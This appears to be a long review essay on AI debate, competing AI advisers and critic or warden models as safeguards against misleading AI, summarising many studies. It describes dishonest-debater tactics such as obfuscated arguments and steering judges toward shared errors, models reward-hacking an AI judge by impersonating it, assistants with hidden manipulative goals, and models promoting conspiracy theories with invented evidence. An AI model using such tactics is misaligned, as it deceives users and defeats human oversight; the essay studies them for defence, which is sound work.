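Collina and colleagues describe their model as an extension of AI debate, but their theorem gives no protection in a debate with assigned sides. An advocate that only wants a "yes" verdict values it equally whether "yes" is right or wrong. Combining its preferences with those of a "no" advocate, in any proportion, still gives no weight to whether the verdict is right, which is all the user cares about. If a right verdict is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, ε is at least one half, so the guarantee of 1 − 2ε is zero or less. Gentzkow and Kamenica's result fits such a debate better, because their prosecutor and defence lawyer also care only about the verdict. The newer theorem suits a market of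 assistants whose makers mostly want to help but lean in different directions.

Collina and colleagues tested whether a good mix exists in practice. They had a model rate 1,000 moral scenarios under one prompt, which stood in for the user, and under 100 reworded prompts, which stood in for imperfectly aligned AIs. The best weighted mix of the 100 had about 52 per cent less squared error than the best single one. The reduction was about 75 per cent when the target was film ratings by real people. A plain average did worse than the best single AI on the films, so the weights matter. Mixes of nine language models' answers also matched people's responses to opinion surveys better than any one model did.

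They also computed equilibria for small artificial markets of up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and in most cases did significantly better with two providers than with one. These results support the assumption and the mathematics, but they don't show that commercial chatbots behave this way, since no models competed to advise a real person.

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with many users, a similar guarantee holds for each user if every provider can tailor its model to that user. If each provider must offer everyone the same model, there can be an equilibrium in which no user learns anything useful. In the paper's example, one provider cares more about keeping the second user ignorant than about informing the first, and its rival has the opposite priorities, so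 both stay silent. A public debate tool that shows everyone the same arguments is closer to the case where each provider offers a single model.

### Claims that advocates can make up

The inspection report protects the car buyer because neither dealer can forge it. If the dealers could only talk, one would say the gearbox was worn and the other would say it was fine, and the buyer couldn't tell who was right. Like dealers without a report, language models can often make false claims, as the inaccurate ones in Hackenburg and colleagues' study show.

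In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) gave one model private facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car and had it write a message to influence a second model, which could check only some of the claims. The senders fabricated and exaggerated much more when claims could not be checked, and turned to leaving things out when they could. The study had no rival sender, but its results suggest that one would help most against omissions, because it could supply the missing fact. A rival can only contradict a fabrication, unless the user can check the claim. Debate therefore needs sources that users can open, or a tool that checks quotations for them.

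Collina and colleagues assume that the user knows how each model behaves and can discount what it says accordingly, rather than requiring every statement to be checkable. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) disputes that AI advisers can commit to a known way of behaving, because they usually speak after seeing the relevant facts and can't bind themselves to a policy that outsiders have verified. It instead uses a classic model of "cheap talk", in which an adviser knows a number between 0 and 1 and wants the user's estimate to be a little too high. If the adviser wants the estimate to be 0.01 too high, the most it can credibly convey is which of seven ranges contains the number. At 0.12, there are only two ranges, below and above 0.26. These figures are for one adviser, but they show how quickly even a small bias reduces the detail an adviser can credibly convey when its claims are neither checkable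 nor bound by a commitment.

Collina and colleagues' assumption has some support, because a model's weights are fixed and a company can't retrain it for each question. They accept, though, that cheap talk may become the better description as AI agents change more over time.

### Biases that every provider shares

The biases in the drug example cancel only because the doctor must prescribe X or Y. Suppose she can also prescribe nothing, and that this would be best for a certain patient, with a benefit of 7 points against 6 for X and 5 for Y. If she doesn't know this, she prescribes X half the time and Y half the time. Each maker averages 7.5 points, including its 4-point bonus when it makes the sale, but would get only 7 if she knew and prescribed nothing, so neither gains by telling her. The patient averages 5.5 points instead of 7. The theorem allows this loss because ε is now 1 and the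 guarantee is 2 points weaker.

Adding providers helps only if their biases differ. Collina and colleagues prove that if providers' deviations from what the user wants are independent and average out to zero, enough providers will satisfy their condition. With ten actions, ten possible states, an error of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, their formula gives 415 providers. A well-chosen mix may need far fewer. But if every company profits from longer conversations or more prescriptions, no number of providers will cancel that bias.

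### What the models ask of the user

Gentzkow and Kamenica's judge takes in all the evidence without effort and updates her beliefs perfectly. They point out that this rules out drowning the other side's information in useless messages. Human readers are easier to overwhelm, and an advocate that can't hide a damaging study can still bury it under twenty other claims. Even when people reason well, the effort of consulting an adviser can change the result. In *Attraction versus Persuasion* (Au and Whitmeyer, 2018), shoppers face search costs, and firms provide full information only if expected quality is high enough or competition is fierce enough.

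Collina and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for a user who is more likely to pick better actions but does not always pick the best one. She still has to report honestly, in every round, how good she expects each action to be, and her information must overlap with the AI's in a particular way. For a choice between two actions, reducing the main error term to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 5 per cent chance of failure, would take more than 100 trillion rounds of conversation under the published formula. A tighter proof might lower that figure greatly, but the current one offers no assurance about a ten-minute chat.

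Their third version makes the fewest assumptions about information. The user tests all the models, chooses the one that serves her best on average, and then consults only that one. Competition still protects her, because a provider that held back useful information could lose her to a rival that disclosed it. But she never hears two sides of a question, and she must be able to tell which model serves her best. A hospital could test the models on past cases with known outcomes, but someone with a single question about a medicine has no such record.

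## The view that a contest rewards persuasion more than truth

An advocate wins a debate by convincing the judge, and sceptics doubt that this favours the truth. If a skilled advocate can make a false case look as good as a true one, adding a second advocate gives the user more to read without helping them tell which case is true.

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from people who wanted debate to work. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people as both the advocates and the judge. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the tests, which used short, tricky problems from the book *Thinking Physics*. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts (it stays the same). Two people who understood the physics debated each problem, one arguing honestly for the right answer and the other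 for a wrong one. The team wanted judges who didn't understand the physics to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

The first debates were free exchanges of short messages, and they didn't work reliably, even with very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. They also broke problems down in the wrong way, then made claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack this breakdown than when they could present their own case.

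So the team kept changing the rules. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), list the problems they found and their fixes, which include these:

| What the dishonest debater did | What the team changed |
|---|---|
| Dodged questions and steered away from weak points | Each round narrows to one claim and one objection, and the last round decides the debate |
| Made true claims with a misleading overall implication | Debaters can argue about whether the claims support the answer |
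| Used vague words and later picked the convenient meaning | The opponent can question a saved copy of the debater who made the statement |
| Claimed too much certainty | A scoring rule heavily penalises confident mistakes |

A judge who just picks a winner each time rewards exaggerated certainty. If a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true and the honest debater says so, a dishonest debater who says 99.99 per cent will look more accurate 98 times out of 100. A scoring rule fixes this once someone knows whether the claim was true. A user who has just read a debate about a medicine doesn't know that, and only sees that one advocate sounded surer.

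None of these rules dealt with obfuscated arguments, in which a long argument contains an error that neither debater can locate.

### An error that neither side can find

Suppose Alice argues that a drug is safe for a patient with a rare heart condition. Her argument has 1,000 steps about doses, enzymes and trial results, and the conclusion follows only if every step is right. In fact the drug is dangerous, and exactly one step is wrong. Bob is confident that the drug is dangerous because he has learned from many similar cases, but neither he nor Alice knows which step is wrong. He can honestly say only that any given step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong.

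Now suppose the drug is safe and all 1,000 steps are right. A dishonest Bob can say exactly the same thing about each step.

A judge who checks 20 steps at random will find nothing wrong 98 per cent of the time if the drug is dangerous, and every time if it is safe. If the judge started out undecided, finding no error in 20 steps raises the probability that the drug is safe from 50 per cent to only about 50.5 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding the error, the judge would need to check 900 steps, which is almost as much work as checking the whole argument without a debate.

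Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number used as a challenge in cryptography. The honest debater uses a quick test that proves the number has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably identify a false one could also factor the number.

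They don't think this trick would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is much harder than checking the test, so a failure to find factors would be weak evidence. But as far as they could tell, they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying, and these were harder to tell apart from honest ones. Honest arguments were also long, and two of them had reached about 30 claims each with less than half written out. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of some small claim.

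Their recipe for an obfuscated argument doesn't require the debater to know where the error is. The debater picks a claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. The claim must also support the answer and sound like something an honest person would say. After doing this enough times, a debater with a wrong answer has many false assumptions and can easily use them to defend it.

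This undermines the 2018 theory, in which two debaters with unlimited computing power could settle any question in PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, the judge can trust only claims in a much more limited class called MA. For those claims, a single system can supply a proof that the judge checks using random choices, so in principle a second advocate is unnecessary.

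The problem also affects honest experts. Barnes and Christiano think experts are often justified in being 90 per cent sure of something without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check at every step. A doctor may recognise a dangerous combination of symptoms from experience. In a debate, that doctor would have to present a long chain of explicit claims instead of relying on experience, and might not spot an error in the opponent's chain.

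In a ten-minute debate in ordinary language, simpler tactics may be a greater danger than obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano say obfuscated arguments are less obviously useful in free-text debates, because a dishonest debater can already be vague, change the subject or deliberately misinterpret the opponent. Most user-facing debates have no rules against these tactics.

### Prover-estimator debate

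In the older protocols, Bob has to choose which of Alice's claims to attack, so he loses if he can't find the error. In prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues move that burden to Alice. She is the prover, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into smaller claims.
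3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims.
4. Alice picks one of them, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for that claim.
5. When a claim is simple enough, human judgement settles it.

Bob loses as many points as Alice gains. She gains points if his probability was wrong in the direction she named, and more for a bigger error. She also gets some points at the start if his first estimate agrees with her answer. Until the last round, the protocol compares Bob's probability for a claim with what his probabilities for its parts imply, so he risks a penalty if he changes his account between rounds.

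In the dangerous drug example, suppose the 1,000 steps are arranged as ten parts, each with ten smaller parts of ten steps. Bob says the drug is almost certainly dangerous and gives each of the ten parts a 10 per cent chance of containing the error. When Alice picks one, he gives each of its smaller parts a 1 per cent chance, and then each single step a 0.1 per cent chance. If Alice insists that the step she has reached is right, she will gain 0.001 points 999 times out of 1,000 and lose 0.999 points the other time, which averages out to zero. Hiding the error no longer helps her, because Bob only needs to give the right probabilities and doesn't need to find the error.

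But a dishonest Bob can give the same numbers when the drug is safe. Each of his probabilities is then only slightly off, so an honest Alice gains only 0.001 points from the last step, even though Bob was completely wrong about the drug. The protocol can't distinguish this true argument from a false one with a hidden error, and it rejects both.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee that an honest Alice can win, but only when her argument is stable. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, whenever each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong. If 1,000 claims must all be true, ρ is 1,000. In the earlier example with 66 papers out of 99, ρ is only 4. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round to make up for points Alice may have lost in earlier rounds. Stability is needed only to protect true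 arguments from rejection, because an honest Bob can beat a false argument on average without it.

An earlier version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, and three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error. Even in the corrected version, the bound on Bob's computation grows quickly with q, the number of parts Alice can name in each round. It includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten.

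Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play the game. They used copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, for both roles and gave them questions about long reading passages. They trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities and rewarded the prover for exposing the estimator's errors, while a stronger model checked the final claims. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play instead of learning to argue truthfully. Guan and Hou think the failure isn't merely a matter of scale, but an experiment with such a small model can't establish that. Before training, the model sometimes failed to state a valid probability. A test with a current frontier model would be far more informative.

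Even if the protocol succeeded, it would do little for someone reading a debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that it lacks the argument and counterargument of the 2018 design, which users are supposed to learn from.

### When the judge's mistakes lean one way

Both theories also depend on a judge who can settle the last small claim. Adding more judges evens out random mistakes but not shared ones, such as mistaking a correlation for a cause. A debater can therefore win by steering the debate towards a mistake that nearly everyone makes.

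Carro and colleagues discuss a 2026 paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, which warns that dishonest debaters could win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors. In a recursive debate, each round narrows the dispute to a smaller claim, so the debaters can influence which small question the judge has to answer. If a judge is wrong about 1 per cent of claims and a dishonest debater can end the debate on any of 100 unrelated ones, there is a 63 per cent chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of them. An honest opponent can try to steer the debate elsewhere, but only if they know which mistakes the judge tends to make.

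*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes the same effect in research done by AI, where the mistakes that remain after optimisation tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. It also argues that debate may fail because existing protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence. If ten studies all rely on the same faulty survey, a debate that examines them one at a time may count them as ten independent reasons to believe the conclusion.

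Some evidence suggests that an opponent makes a judge harder to fool. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems, with an AI judge giving the rewards. A model trained without an opponent learned to cheat, for example by impersonating the judge or writing "The judge is convinced". Training with an opponent reduced this cheating. When the researchers weakened the judge, letting the first model answer its opponent's objections restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no such reply. So argument can partly make up for a weak judge, at least in mathematics, where an objection can often point to a definite error. But Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Wells and others in which debate training made models more accurate at mathematics, yet the debaters still learned to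 exploit the judge.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute, suggests a remedy in which Bob can overwrite the judge's answers to a small share of questions, say 1 per cent. Alice then wins only if her argument survives whichever answers he changes. This protects against unknown errors as long as they are rare, but the post points out that how rare they are depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong about only 1 per cent of the questions they normally face, but trained debaters could ask them strange questions that fall mostly within that 1 per cent.

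### Why a jury might help, and why a lone user has none

According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and his co-authors propose diverse juries as another remedy. The basic mathematics comes from the Condorcet jury theorem. As *The doctrinal paradox* (2018) states it, if jurors decide independently and each is right more than half the time, the chance that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the jury grows. For an odd number of jurors N, each right with probability p, that chance is

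P = Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than N/2.

*Accord* (2026), a proposal for settling disputes by jury, notes that below one half the effect reverses and a larger panel makes the error worse:

| Each juror is right | 1 juror | 11 jurors | 101 jurors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 40% of the time | 40% | 25% | 2% |

A debater that can steer will look for claims in the bottom row, so a big jury of similar people could be worse than a single judge. Diversity helps by making such claims harder to find. Suppose each of three jurors is wrong about 10 per cent of claims. If they are all wrong about the same claims, the debater can exploit all of that 10 per cent. If their errors are independent, a majority is wrong about only 2.8 per cent, and if no two jurors are ever wrong about the same claim, the majority is always right. Even 2.8 per cent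 may be enough for a debater that can search through thousands of claims, which is why Voudouris and his co-authors stress the worst claims a debater can find more than the jury's average accuracy.

Carro and colleagues tested juries on debates about little-known technologies, combining people's answers after the debates into group votes. The groups were right 65 per cent of the time when each vote was weighted by the person's confidence, and 62.5 per cent when votes counted equally. Accuracy was 40-odd per cent before the debates, and individuals were right about 61 per cent of the time after them, so most of the improvement didn't come from voting.

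The results from juries of AI models make it clearer why diversity matters. Going from three judges to seven didn't reliably improve accuracy. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed seven-model juries from 58 to 64 per cent, but lowered that of juries made up of copies of one model from 51 to 48 per cent. In those uniform juries, judges in the minority gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The mixed juries differed in the personas the researchers gave them as well as in their models, so it isn't clear which difference helped.

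Using several models doesn't guarantee diverse errors either. *SLMJury* (2026) tested every three-judge jury from its five best small models. The best jury was right 89.61 per cent of the time, barely more than the best single model at 89.55 per cent, because the top models shared most of their mistakes. By the formula in that paper, seven judges whose errors have an average correlation of 0.5 reduce random error only as much as 1.75 independent judges would, and adding more such judges can't raise that figure above two.

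Someone at home with a question about a medicine judges the debate alone, so none of this protects them from a common misconception. A product could show the user the verdict of a panel of AI judges, but the user would then be trusting the panel, and reading the debate would add little protection.

How much this threatens today's user-facing debates depends on how developers train the advocates. Off-the-shelf models have had little chance to learn where judges go wrong, but that would change if a company rewarded its advocates for winning over users. Advocates could also learn a lot about a user's misconceptions from earlier conversations. Even without training to win over users, an advocate can benefit from a bias, as Liu and colleagues found with their detective stories.

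### Rival AIs as a defence against persuasion

Some people who worry about persuasive AI hope that competing systems will expose each other's lies. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay about AI advisers in government, argues, however, that even if two AIs don't collude, their disagreement will protect people only about as well as AI debate works, which is uncertain. The rival must also be inclined to expose the lie and able to do so, and it can't correct what another AI has told a minister if it never sees it.

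User-facing debate answers part of this objection. Both advocates see the same exchange, and because they are assigned opposite sides, each has to find fault with the other. The essay recommends placing AIs with conflicting goals where they can catch each other's lies. But it also predicts that much persuasion will work by highlighting some evidence and ignoring the rest, with no explicit lie to catch, and it describes a hypothetical adviser that has been right so often that its client has stopped checking.

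In the essay's main scenario, a politician asks a dishonest AI for the evidence against its claim, and it supplies the weakest counterarguments it can find. A debate between two advocates from one company could fail in the same way. If the underlying model favoured one answer, it could argue the other side badly, and the user would become more confident in a false belief because they seemed to have heard both sides.

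## The view that one accurate assistant or a critic protects users better

People who favour a single assistant find it strange to protect the public by having one AI defend a wrong answer. They would rather make the ordinary assistant accurate and, if that isn't enough, add a second AI that reads the conversation and comments only when something looks wrong.

### Making the assistant stick to the truth

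*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. They then talked with an AI model that the researchers had told either to promote or to debunk the theory, and rated it again. About nine in ten of the theories were false, according to an automated fact-check.

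The first three experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it promoted the theory | Change when it debunked the theory | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to argue only with accurate information | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

In the first two experiments, promoting a theory worked about as well as debunking it, and people thought the promoting AI had better arguments. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, because the standard model still tried to promote the theory in 97 per cent of conversations. But debunking produced more large changes of mind. With the safeguards removed, it moved 16 per cent of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent for promotion.

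Telling the model to be accurate reduced the effect of promoting the theory by roughly two-thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. In about 15 per cent of the promoting conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory, and in setting out the facts it often ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64 per cent of the standard model's effect. It could do this by choosing suggestive true facts and leaving out the context. An accurate assistant therefore needs to give a fair overall picture as well as avoid false statements. A rival advocate might help provide that picture.

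After the conversations in which an AI promoted false claims, the researchers told people that it had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted the claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended up 5.8 points lower than before people had spoken to either AI. This is encouraging for safeguards in which a second AI corrects the first. But these people already knew which AI to believe, and readers of a debate don't get that information.

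In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues used four of the most advanced models of the time and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other side, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Developers can therefore build a capable model that resists instructions to mislead, though the other three models didn't resist. A model like GPT-5.2 would probably be a poor advocate for a false answer, so a company may have to weaken this protection to run debates with assigned sides.

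An assistant doesn't seem to need a persuasive manner to correct false beliefs. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Debunking worked about as well when the researchers told the AI to inform people rather than persuade them, and when they replaced the conversation with a single message tailored to the person. Presenting the exchange as a debate between the person and the AI also made little difference. The effect shrank substantially only when the researchers told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments.

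These experiments support using a single assistant on topics where the model already has the facts. They provide less evidence about questions the assistant gets wrong, which are the ones where a user most needs a second opinion.

### A second AI that only warns

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested a second AI that gives the user private advice. They had 120 people make four decisions with an AI's help: whom to hire, which files to let a coding assistant open, which business plan to pitch and which of three funds to invest in. The assistant had a hidden goal in two of the decisions, such as selling the fund with the high broker fee, and was honest in the other two.

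Some participants also had a "warden", a second model that read the conversation and could send them a note after each of the assistant's messages. The warden couldn't block anything, and the assistant had no access to its notes. In one investment conversation, the warden pointed out that the broker was playing down expected returns and advised the user to stick to their own calculations.

The assistant with a hidden goal achieved it 65.4 per cent of the time without a warden and 30.4 per cent of the time with one. The rate fell by 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for file access and 38 for the business plan. It fell by only 19 points for hiring, which could have been due to chance.

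The warden was an older and weaker model than the assistant it watched. In simulations where AI models played the users, the hostile assistant succeeded 34.7 per cent of the time with no warden, 13.5 per cent with a weak one and 10.8 per cent with one as capable as itself. The warden worked much better when it could explain its concern than when it could only flag a risk. The simulated users followed its advice more closely than real people did, so these results are more useful for comparing wardens than for predicting how much they would help the public.

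The warden also made people suspicious of honest assistants. When the assistant was honest, people made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often with a warden than without one. The warden sometimes misclassified an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths and weaknesses as manipulation. Some of the wrong decisions did less harm than it seems, because people who refused an honest coding assistant access to a folder typically offered it the specific files instead.

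A warden's value depends on how common hostile assistants are. It prevents 35 bad decisions in every 100 made with a hostile assistant and causes 8.6 in every 100 made with an honest one. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the warden does more good than harm only when more than about one assistant in five is hostile. That share seems high for the chatbots most people use. A warden makes more sense where being fooled does much more harm than being too careful, such as when a program requests access to all of someone's files.

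*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit in a study of 150 people who planned a trip and researched a work presentation with an AI. The researchers had planted manipulative behaviour in the conversations, including flattery and favouring particular brands. A cartoon dog on the screen warned some participants when a separate model detected the manipulation. People followed 71.7 per cent of the manipulative recommendations without any help, and 53.7 per cent with warnings at the moment of manipulation. Neither teaching people about the tactics beforehand nor making them write a response to each warning significantly helped.

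Participants could also flag manipulative messages themselves, but 80 per cent never flagged one, and the warnings didn't make them noticeably better at it. A warning can apparently change what someone does without teaching them to recognise manipulation, so they may be no safer once the warnings stop.

Both studies tested protection against an assistant that pushes people towards a choice. An assistant that gives an outdated dose for a medicine by mistake may show no sign of manipulation. To catch the error, the second AI has to check whether the answer is right.

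### How a critic differs from an opposing advocate

An opposing advocate has to object whether or not the answer is right, so its objection alone is no evidence of an error, and it helps only if the user can judge its arguments. A critic is free to agree, so its objection is some evidence of an error, provided it is good at spotting them. But a critic can also miss an error, and its approval may then make the user more confident in a wrong answer, whereas an opposing advocate would at least have looked for a case against that answer.

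Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested critics with AI judges. One model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. They call this a debate, but neither model had an assigned side. The judge's score gave equal weight to its performance on right and wrong solutions. In three of five combinations of models, the critic improved that score by 7 to 16 percentage points, mostly by helping the judge reject wrong solutions.

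Almost all of the improvement came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds added no measurable benefit. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second model that argued for its own solution didn't produce the same benefit. If people respond in the same way, a user could get most of the benefit of a debate from an answer and one short critique.

In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and it didn't help. It also led the judges to check less themselves. Without a critic, they had checked the solution in 67 to 82 per cent of the cases where they reached a correct verdict. With a critic, that fell to between 16 and 31 per cent. People may also stop checking once they have a critic to rely on. A critic of computer code can name an input that makes the program fail, which is much easier for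 a judge to check than most objections to medical advice.

A single assistant can also give the arguments against its own answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high-school graduates an AI's answers to difficult science and mathematics questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned money for judging them correctly. Their published figures imply these acceptance rates:

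| What participants saw | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and arguments for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Arguments for an answer made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Adding arguments against it made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though no two systems debated each other. Each group had only 25 people, and each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

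### Letting the AI choose what to argue

In the cloth-mask study, the single adviser that lost to debate argued for a wrong answer half the time, so Rahman and colleagues' result doesn't settle how accurate an ordinary assistant must be to beat debate. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed a fairer comparison in which the AI chooses its own side. Training works like this:

1. The AI picks an answer to a question.
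2. It writes the most convincing justification it can.
3. A non-expert says how likely the answer is to be right, and the AI receives that probability as its reward.

After training, the user takes the answer the AI picks. Even an AI inclined to mislead people learns to pick right answers if those are easier to argue for than wrong ones. Roger notes that developers already train chatbots in a similar way when they reward replies that people rate highly. An open consultant is therefore more like an ordinary assistant than a consultant with an assigned side is.

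Open consultancy can beat debate when the judge is erratic. Suppose a non-expert judge gives the argument for the right answer 55 points on average and the argument for the wrong answer 50, but each score varies at random with a standard deviation of 30 points. In a debate, the judge compares the two arguments and chooses the right one only about 55 per cent of the time. In open consultancy, the AI chooses which answer to argue for. It can't predict the random part of the score, so it does best by always arguing for the right answer.

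This example holds only if an argument is just as convincing on its own as it is next to its rival. Researchers who work on debate disputed that premise in replies to Roger's post. One pointed out that you can write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is a fraction and another that it isn't. Someone who sees only one of these might accept it, but someone who sees both has to work out which is wrong. Roger agreed that debate will probably work better for very capable AIs, partly for this reason, but thinks only experiments can show when the difference starts to matter.

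An open consultant can also do worse than a coin toss, which would be right half the time. If the wrong answer is easier to argue for, the consultant learns to give it every time.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used AI judges to compare open consultancy, in which one AI chooses an answer and argues for it, with open debate, in which a second AI has to oppose the chosen answer. The AI chose the right answer to 88 per cent of questions about a text that the judge couldn't see, and to 84 per cent of questions in areas such as mathematics and general knowledge. In open consultancy, judges found the AI equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. Compared with consultancy, judges in open debate did slightly worse when the AI's choice was right and much better when it was wrong.

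The better format overall therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. On the questions about a hidden text, judges were more accurate with open consultancy. On the others, weaker judges also did better with open consultancy, while the strongest judge did about equally well with both formats. Today's models make fewer mistakes than the 2024 ones, which favours a single assistant, but when that assistant is wrong, the user hears no argument against it.

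### When users can't tell that the assistant is wrong

The main objection to relying on one assistant is that users can't tell an accurate one from a misleading one. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability and then discuss five of them with an AI adviser. On the first four, the adviser either always argued for the right answer or always argued for the wrong one.

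In the third of their four experiments, the last discussion was about the question that the person had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 per cent on average. Both kinds of adviser now argued for the wrong answer. This is how often people gave up their right answer after a conversation:

| | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the correct answer after each question | 67% | 21% |
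| People got no feedback | 38% | 48% |

When people got no feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not make them more wary of an adviser. The adviser that had always been wrong persuaded 48 per cent of people and the one that had always been right persuaded 38 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. People who ask a chatbot about a medicine or a historical event often get no feedback either, or get it too late.

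After seeing the adviser proved right four times, 67 per cent of these people let it persuade them to give up a correct answer they had been almost sure of. This is a problem for the accurate assistant too. It makes fewer mistakes, but users who have learned to trust it may be more likely to believe the ones it still makes.

People had some ability to tell true from false. On the first four questions, without feedback, the adviser persuaded 81 per cent of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 48 per cent when it was wrong. This difference disappeared when the adviser stated an answer without discussing it, so something in the conversation helped people recognise the truth. But it helped only when they were already confident. On the last question of the second experiment, which people were unsure about, the adviser persuaded about 90 per cent of them without feedback, whatever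 its record and whether or not it was right.

Jones and colleagues told the adviser to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie, which no developer of a truthful assistant would do. Their results don't count against such an assistant if people can get one, but they do mean that users have to rely on the developer or outside testers to know whether they have one. Published accuracy scores could replace some of the missing feedback, but users can't tell from a good average score whether a particular answer is wrong.

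An opposing adviser might have given people the warning they otherwise got only from feedback, but it might also have talked them out of the first adviser's correct answers. Jones and colleagues didn't test a second adviser, so their experiments can't show which effect would be larger.

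## Whether debate helps people answer questions they cannot check

Researchers who have tested a second adviser have mostly asked the judge to answer reading-comprehension questions about a story that only the two advocates have read.

The questions come from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The stories are fictional and obscure, so general knowledge helps little. The researchers keep the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and assign each to an advocate, who argues for it and quotes the story. In later versions, software checks each quotation and marks the genuine ones, so an advocate can still choose misleading quotations but can't pass off an invented one as verified.

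Most of what researchers believed about debate before 2025 came from five studies between 2022 and 2024 that used or extended this design. The first two found that debate didn't help.

### The first tests with people

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers and pick up to three short extracts in support. The judges, 194 online workers, could also look at the story, but they had only 90 seconds per question, too little to read it.

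On the largest group of questions, judges were right 68.0 per cent of the time with the story alone and 73.3 per cent with the extracts as well. Adding the arguments brought no further improvement, with judges right 71.7 per cent of the time. In a later survey, nearly a quarter of the workers who replied said they had come to distrust the arguments and ignored them.

The writers had not seen the opposing arguments, so nobody had rebutted anything. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments. It used 16 judges, the better-performing half of a pilot group, and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement. The judges could decline to answer, and halfway through the study the researchers changed the scoring to make declining more attractive.

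| What judges saw | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story and extracts, weak reason to decline | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| The same with arguments and counter-arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Story and extracts, strong reason to decline | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| The same with arguments and counter-arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

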